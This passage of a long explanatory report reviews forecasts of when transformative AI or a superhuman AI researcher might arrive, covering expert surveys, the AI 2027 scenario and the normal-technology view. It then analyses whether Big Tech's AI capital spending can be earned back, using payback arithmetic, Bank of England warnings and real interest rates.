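*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. AI could also ease the limit on experiments by reducing the computing time each one needs. In an internal Anthropic test that asks models to make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, Tom's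 Hardware reports. Code that engineers have already spent years tuning leaves much less room for improvement than a test exercise does.

The supply of chips may limit AI research later even if it has not done so yet. If researchers used to skip experiments because programming them took too long, AI could speed up their work at first by letting them run those experiments. Once they have enough experiments ready to keep every chip busy, faster programming will help much less. If this happens at Anthropic, its staff will continue to report larger gains from AI, but the pace at which its models improve will stop increasing.

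## When transformative AI might arrive

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, so nobody could confirm its arrival until the economy had been changing for years. Most forecasters therefore predict when AI will reach some level of ability, which could be checked sooner. AI could reach some of these levels long before others, but readers often compare the predicted dates as if they referred to the same event.

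### The thresholds that forecasters use

| Threshold | What has to be true | Includes physical work | Requires wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | No | No |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | No | No |
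| Every task | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No |
| Every job | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No |
| Transformative AI | The economy changes at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution | Not necessarily | Yes |

The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, uses the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as its main threshold (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Such a system would do only AI research, so most of the economy might look the same on the day it arrived.

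AGI has many definitions, and the table uses the one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An AI that cost five times as much as a human worker would meet this definition, though few employers would buy it. But if the price of a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, such an AI would cost no more than a worker about eight months later.

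A small change in the threshold used to define transformative AI can move its forecast arrival by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent gave even odds of AI reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

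### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The best-known example of how much wording matters is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

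The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, but they suggest several explanations. The 774 people who answered the question about jobs first had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last machines could replace. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

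The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% date for AI able to do every task was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight, which produced the often-quoted date of 2047.

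Researchers' forecasts hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2061 and every job within 122 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey that put the 50% date for a similar threshold at 2060, and a 2022 survey also gave 2060 for every task. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey is now out of date because it came before reasoning models and capable agents.

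### What experts expected in 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the "if". An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The chance reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

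The panel's date for AGI is slightly later than the 2023 survey's date for AI that can do every task, although AGI leaves out physical work and should be easier to achieve. One possible reason is that the panel forecast when its members would agree that AGI exists, and they might argue about that for years after it arrives.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, whose examples include electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it, whose examples include agriculture and the rise of humans. Yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). They may believe that AI can transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. They may also have been inconsistent, since few people check their answers against each other.

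### The case for arrival within ten years

The case for transformative AI by the mid-2030s has four premises:

1. AI abilities keep growing at about the recent pace.
2. The growth carries over to physical work and work that needs judgment.
3. The money, chips and electricity available for AI keep growing.
4. Companies and households use AI soon after it becomes able to do the work.

The first premise has the strongest evidence, since the best public time horizon grew from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months. AI may not need a one-year horizon to do a year's work. Cotra points out that people can almost always divide a project of several years into pieces that last a few weeks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because it helps when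 everyone on a project understands all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

Evidence for the second premise is weaker. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and robots still have trouble in ordinary homes.

The third premise cannot hold for the whole decade if growth is very high. If spending on AI doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times as high after ten years. AI companies could also buy a larger share of the world's computing power, but only up to a limit. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Getting all of it would only roughly triple the amount they add.

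The fourth premise has not held so far in most of the economy. Many American workers use generative AI, but they use it in only 6.3% of working hours.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case differently, into claims about self-improving AI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the transformation of society. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. Someone can therefore expect AI to do nearly all work eventually and still think this is many decades away.

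### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The shortest forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research. Its abilities could then keep growing with fewer new chips, and faster research might also solve the remaining problems in robotics.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described this path in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

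The same group has since moved its dates in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing fast. Kokotajlo also decided, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, that such an AI would need a one-year horizon at 80% success instead of a three-year one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later called it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which horizon is long enough.

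In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, then used several methods to estimate the date.

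| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
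| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's own figures and on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. That estimate is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3.

The group's own model is another reason for caution. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model rather than the measurement for the mismatch, and have looked for the model's mistakes. But if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the August model and its later dates were much less wrong.

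### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once told the Limitless Podcast that he saw a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Part of the evidence is AI companies' growing use of their own models. Over one summer, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

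Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs that ability, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand and often value a proof only as a means to that. Patiently testing many combinations of known ideas should therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. For example, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

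The analogy works only if researchers can measure progress toward general intelligence as easily as they can check a proof. One critic objected that defining the right measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Pretraining loss is easy to check but, as GPT-4o and o3 showed, captures only part of what matters. Learning a new game quickly is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but a model trained to do this may end up good only at learning games.

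Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, yet it cannot replace his video editor. He expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would make AI better at everything, including video editing. His forecast therefore requires that AI can soon do the whole job of AI research, but not that today's models are close to doing most jobs.

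### Progress that has to wait for chips and data

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation, but his median date for it is 2040. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil said they mainly disagreed about whether AI can improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If Erdil is right, progress will continue, but companies will have to keep building data centers and collecting data to sustain it.

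These probabilities are closer than the dates suggest. A median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, so a modest change in the probability can move the median by many years. Someone who assigns a 55% chance to full automation by 2029 has a median before 2029. If they assigned 20% instead and spread the rest over several decades, their median could easily be 2040. Both debaters agreed that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

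Other forecasts fall between these. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development. In an interview summarized by Wilbin, Cotra expected AI to automate its own research in the early 2030s.

Erdil has also moved his date much earlier. In a previous conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought it would take about 30 years to automate everything people can do remotely. His new date is sooner even though it is for full automation, which also includes physical work.

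On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and a former colleague, Matthew, also discussed when they expected sustained economic growth above 5% a year and other milestones. Their estimates differed by a factor of two or three, partly because they disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy through superhuman researchers or by automating ordinary work. Developing superhuman researchers might take only one breakthrough in one laboratory, while automating ordinary work requires AI with common sense and practical skill, which have improved more slowly than its ability in mathematics.

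### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, not that it is unimportant. They also call electricity and the internet normal. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

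Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore all be right that transformative AI, as defined here, is coming. Kokotajlo disagrees with the other two about when its effects will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor see invention as only the first stage. Companies then have to turn the technology into useful products, and people have to change how they work, which took decades for earlier technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of human and organizational change will limit the transformation more than the pace of AI progress will.

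The theory is about how AI spreads, so news about what AI can do is weak evidence for or against it. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who adopted their view because of the disappointment might have misunderstood it. Likewise, the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the theory. Much stronger evidence against it would be companies reorganizing within months of getting a better model.

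They also have doubts about the second premise. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They cite the experiment in which experts rejected two AI-written research papers, and they plan to repeat it with newer models.

Narayanan says the theory holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore not settle the argument, because companies, courts and hospitals would still have to decide what to let it do.

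The delay is partly a choice. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether regulators could speed up drug testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. If governments and companies removed many such obstacles, the transformation could come sooner without further progress in AI.

### How each premise moves the date

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each premise matters. Suppose AI needs five more years at today's pace to do nearly all routine desk work, and two more to do physical work and work that requires judgment. If companies then need three years to put it to use, the transformation comes after ten years, at the end of 2036.

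| Change | Calculation in years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 2036 |
| AI automates its own research after one year and triples the pace | 1 + (6 ÷ 3) + 3 = 6 | 2032 |
| Computing power levels off after three years, which halves the pace | 3 + (4 × 2) + 3 = 14 | 2040 |
| Abilities grow half as fast from the start | 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 | 2043 |
| Physical and judgment-heavy work takes 12 more years instead of two | 5 + 12 + 3 = 20 | 2046 |
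| Companies need 20 years to put AI to use | 5 + 2 + 20 = 27 | 2053 |
| Abilities grow half as fast and companies need 20 years | 10 + 4 + 20 = 34 | 2060 |

Kokotajlo and Patel accept all four premises and expect something like the second row. Erdil thinks this row is unlikely, so in his view progress would depend on the supply of chips and data. Narayanan and Kapoor, like many of the economists in the 2025–2026 survey, reject the assumption that companies will need only three years.

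In this example, slow adoption delays the transformation more than any other single change, from ten years away to 27. Faster progress in AI would also offset this delay the least. If abilities grew three times as fast from now on but companies still needed 20 years to adopt AI, the transformation would take about 22 years. The sequence is too strict, however, because companies can start using AI for desk work before it can do physical work. AI could also help them reorganize, so the 20 years might shrink as AI improved.

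### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected fast progress, but had put the chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

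| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |
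| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Cotra's two forecasts show how easily a forecaster can overcorrect. The January forecast almost matched the horizon METR measured in November. In March, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had made that forecast look much too conservative, and Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, nearly four times the November figure. The comparison is inexact because METR used a new set of tasks in November. Still, one surprisingly good model was weak evidence for such a large change.

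AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but by less than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own forecasts and could have been generous, though they do report the failed SWE-bench prediction.

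Predictions about AI replacing people have more often come too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
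- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only success was the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks attention-grabbing predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Among the misses, Amodei was only a little early about his own company, since by 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its programs. Hinton was much further off, since radiologists using AI in the Swedish mammogram trial still made more than half as many readings as those without it.

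Todd thinks AI company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they predict within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. In early 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Multiplying five years by the same factor of one to three gives a date between 2030 and 2040. But Todd's rule is based on short forecasts made during a period of unusually fast progress, and may not hold for longer ones.

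The record is thus better evidence for the first premise than for the fourth. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated adoption, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Someone who adjusts for these errors should expect AGI earlier than the panel's date of 2050, but has much less reason to shorten the time between AGI and an economic transformation.

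Several forecasts will soon be easy to check. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If robots can do this in ordinary homes, the second premise will have much better support. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and companies have not deliberately slowed down, the shortest forecasts will have failed.

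## Whether the money invested in AI can be earned back

AI could benefit its users by much more than it costs to provide and still lose money for the people investing in it today. This could happen if they build too much too soon, or if competition pushes prices down until customers get nearly all the benefit. People who ask whether AI is a bubble often confuse whether AI is valuable with whether its investors will earn a reasonable return.

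Investors can lose their money even when use of a technology grows as they expected, as happened with fiber-optic cable. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously, and it did, but they laid far more cable than customers needed at the time, and the price of sending data collapsed. Global Crossing, which built a worldwide network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything. A Singapore company later bought a majority of the business for $250 million, and the cables went on carrying internet traffic for years.

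Building too early could be even more costly with AI, because computer chips don't last for decades as fiber does. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. However, much of the fiber lay unused at first, while there is little sign of idle AI equipment so far. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

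### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other parts of the company.

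The companies used to pay for this investment easily out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Free cash flow normally falls when a company invests heavily, but these companies will now have to fund further growth in spending from higher earnings or borrowing.

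### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless. If investors want a return of 10% a year on the money still tied up in it, the equipment must earn

yearly income = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n is the number of years. This comes to about $26.4 billion a year, after the company has paid for electricity, staff and other running costs. In the first year, $10 billion of that is the investors' return and the other $16.4 billion repays part of the cost.

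| Change to the example | Income needed each year per $100 billion |
|---|---|
| None | $26.4 billion |
| The equipment lasts six years | $23.0 billion |
| The equipment lasts three years | $40.2 billion |
| It earns nothing in the first year | $34.7 billion |
| Investors want 12% instead of 10% | $27.7 billion |

The lifetime of the equipment matters much more than the return investors demand. Nobody knows yet how long that lifetime will be. A six-year-old chip may still run, but a company will switch it off if newer chips do the same work for less than the cost of the old one's electricity.

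The next table applies the five-year rule to the midpoint of each company's October forecast.

| Company | Expected spending in 2026 | Income needed each year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $58 billion |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | $53 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion | $37 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | $193 billion |

The total is somewhat too high, because buildings last much longer than chips. If all four companies divided their spending as Alphabet does, with servers lasting six years and buildings 20, they would need about $139 billion a year. But these figures cover only one year's spending. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will need another $264 billion a year under the five-year rule, for a total of $457 billion.

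### Counting the same dollar several times

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Most of Nvidia's revenue is spending by cloud companies and AI developers. It doesn't show that AI is profitable, because it is part of the cost that still has to be earned back.

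Adding up the revenues of AI suppliers can count the same money more than once. Carollo and colleagues explain that AI developers buy or lease much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Suppose customers pay a developer $10 billion, the developer pays $8 billion of that to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $6 billion on chips. The developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker report $24 billion of revenue between them, but customers paid only $10 billion.

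A developer can also pay its cloud bill with investors' money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, will count whatever it spends on their computing as revenue. Such deals can be sound, since a developer with growing sales may reasonably buy capacity in advance. But only payments from households and businesses outside the AI industry can repay everyone in the end.

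### Comparing the target with sales

*Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in cloud sales at both companies in October. Amazon's cloud business can be roughly compared with the payback target because Amazon reports that business's spending separately. At its third-quarter pace, the business spends about $204 billion a year. Under the five-year rule, one year of that spending has to earn $54 billion a year, and two years of it would have to earn $108 billion a year.

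The whole business had sales of about $129 billion in 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes it can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Even from the 2025 level, two years of 40% growth would add $124 billion to yearly sales, and the actual increase should be larger because sales also grew in 2026. Running costs will take part of that, and Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Some of the equipment replaces old machines, so it doesn't need new customers. On these numbers, Amazon could earn its money back, but only if sales grow about as fast as Jassy hopes.

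Meta is further from earning back its investment, because it has no comparable cloud business and must rely mainly on its own products. The company says its AI model Muse is still very expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says the model can then become profitable once it brings in enough revenue.

Falling prices make these forecasts harder. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given AI capability falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a company has to sell 13 times as much of it each year to keep the same revenue. If better software causes the drop, the same chips can produce 13 times as much, and their owner loses nothing as long as customers buy the extra output. If better chips cause it, owners of older chips lose revenue because their chips produce no more than before and the output sells for less.

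### How much AI is worth to its users

The time that American workers say AI saves them gives a rough idea of its value. They reported saving 2.2% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026. US output is about $32 trillion a year, and roughly half of national income goes to employees' pay and benefits. If an hour saved is worth what the employer pays for it, the saving is worth about $350 billion a year.

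The $350 billion of saved time is more than the $193 billion that the 2026 spending has to earn, so AI may already be valuable enough to justify one year's investment, but it is less than the $457 billion needed for 2026 and 2027 together. Sellers will also collect only part of the value, because employers have no reason to pay the full value of the time they save. If customers keep half, the time saved would have to rise from 2.2% of hours to about 5.7% to cover both years.

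The comparison leaves out users in other countries, use at home, and agents doing work that nobody would have done by hand. Counting these would make the target easier to reach. But workers may overestimate the time they save, and their employers may not turn that time into output.

### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. For shareholders to earn 10% a year without dividends, the company would have to be worth about $4.5 trillion by 2036. If it were then valued at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit would have to be about $180 billion. A profit that large is possible, since Nvidia made $65 billion in its latest quarter. But Anthropic would have to keep its profits high while rivals offer similar models and the price of a given ability keeps falling.

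Share prices are also a poor forecast of profits. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model, developed and written up mostly by AI agents, in which investors buy AI shares partly as insurance. A programmer who fears being replaced might buy them because they would pay off if AI cut the programmer's income. Such a buyer will accept a price that looks too high by ordinary standards. The prices are unstable as well. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) reports that Nasdaq composite companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, then recovered part of it.

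### The Bank of England's warning about borrowing

If shareholders pay for a data center that fails, they bear the loss, but if the owner borrowed the money, the loss can spread to banks, pension funds and other lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to reach others. The Bank also says that AI investment has supported global growth.

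According to Dow Jones, the Bank estimates that the large cloud companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (promises to pay that a company does not report as debt) at over $4 trillion. Much of the risk lies in separate companies that own the data centers and depend on rent or guarantees from the cloud companies.

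Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and others will provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times what it expects to invest this year.

EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has named three risks: markets may overvalue the returns, profits may arrive late, and the public may lose trust in AI. The payback example shows why late profits matter. If equipment with a five-year life earns nothing in its first year, it has to earn almost a third more in each of the remaining four. AI could therefore spread as far as its supporters expect and still cause large losses if it does so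 a few years late.

### Interest rates as a forecast of growth

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation, are a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect transformative AI. Someone who earns $50,000 now and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and would happily borrow. If most people expected their incomes to grow like this, real rates would rise because lenders could charge much more.

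Rates would also rise if people expected AI to cause human extinction, because there would be no point in saving for a future without people. The standard formula combines both effects:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending next year, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

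Share prices are a less clear signal. Fast growth would raise future profits, but it would also come with higher interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices.

To test the argument, Chow and colleagues compared the yields of inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with the growth that followed. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The comparison contains few independent periods, but they found a similar link using forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. None of this evidence covers growth close to 30%.

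### What current rates imply

Real interest rates have risen quickly. The US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.94% in January 2026 (Tipswatch, *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS*, 2026) and 2.44% in July (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026). On December 2 the yield was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

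Suppose that growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% at the end of 2034, so that the last two years of a ten-year bond fall in the fast period. With the same impatience and γ as before, the formula gives these yields:

| Chance investors give to the jump | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 8.6% |

With rates at 2.91%, bond investors are evidently not confident of explosive growth within ten years, though a small chance of it would hardly affect rates. The inputs to the formula are also guesses, so the change in rates may be more informative than the level. If AI explained the whole rise since January, investors could have gone from ruling out explosive growth to giving it about a one-in-five chance. They could equally have raised their forecast of ordinary growth by one percentage point a year, which would fit the strong claim.

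When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that transformative AI was either a long way off or badly underestimated by the markets. Anyone sure that the markets are wrong can borrow at today's rates and expect to repay the loan easily out of a much higher income. But most households can't borrow enough to move the market, and few lenders will lend against income that a borrower expects AI to bring.

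### Other reasons for higher rates

Governments are also borrowing heavily. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise in real borrowing costs to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. If companies push up rates by borrowing to build data centers, the higher rates reflect current spending and are weak evidence of whether investors expect growth to take off.

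Even this effect may be small. Data centers could soon account for about a fifth of US private investment, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Yet total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because companies and households are building fewer homes and other structures. As a result, overall demand for investment money has not risen much.

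*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes high long-term yields to government debt. When AI shares fell sharply in early November over fears of tighter rules for data centers, long-term yields hardly moved, although they should have dropped if AI borrowing had been keeping them high. That test covers only one week, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield then rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between November 6 and November 16. Expectations for AI in the 2030s are unlikely to have changed enough in ten days to explain that rise.

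Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied a longer period in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*. They examined the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day periods around important AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

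### Why good news about AI might lower rates

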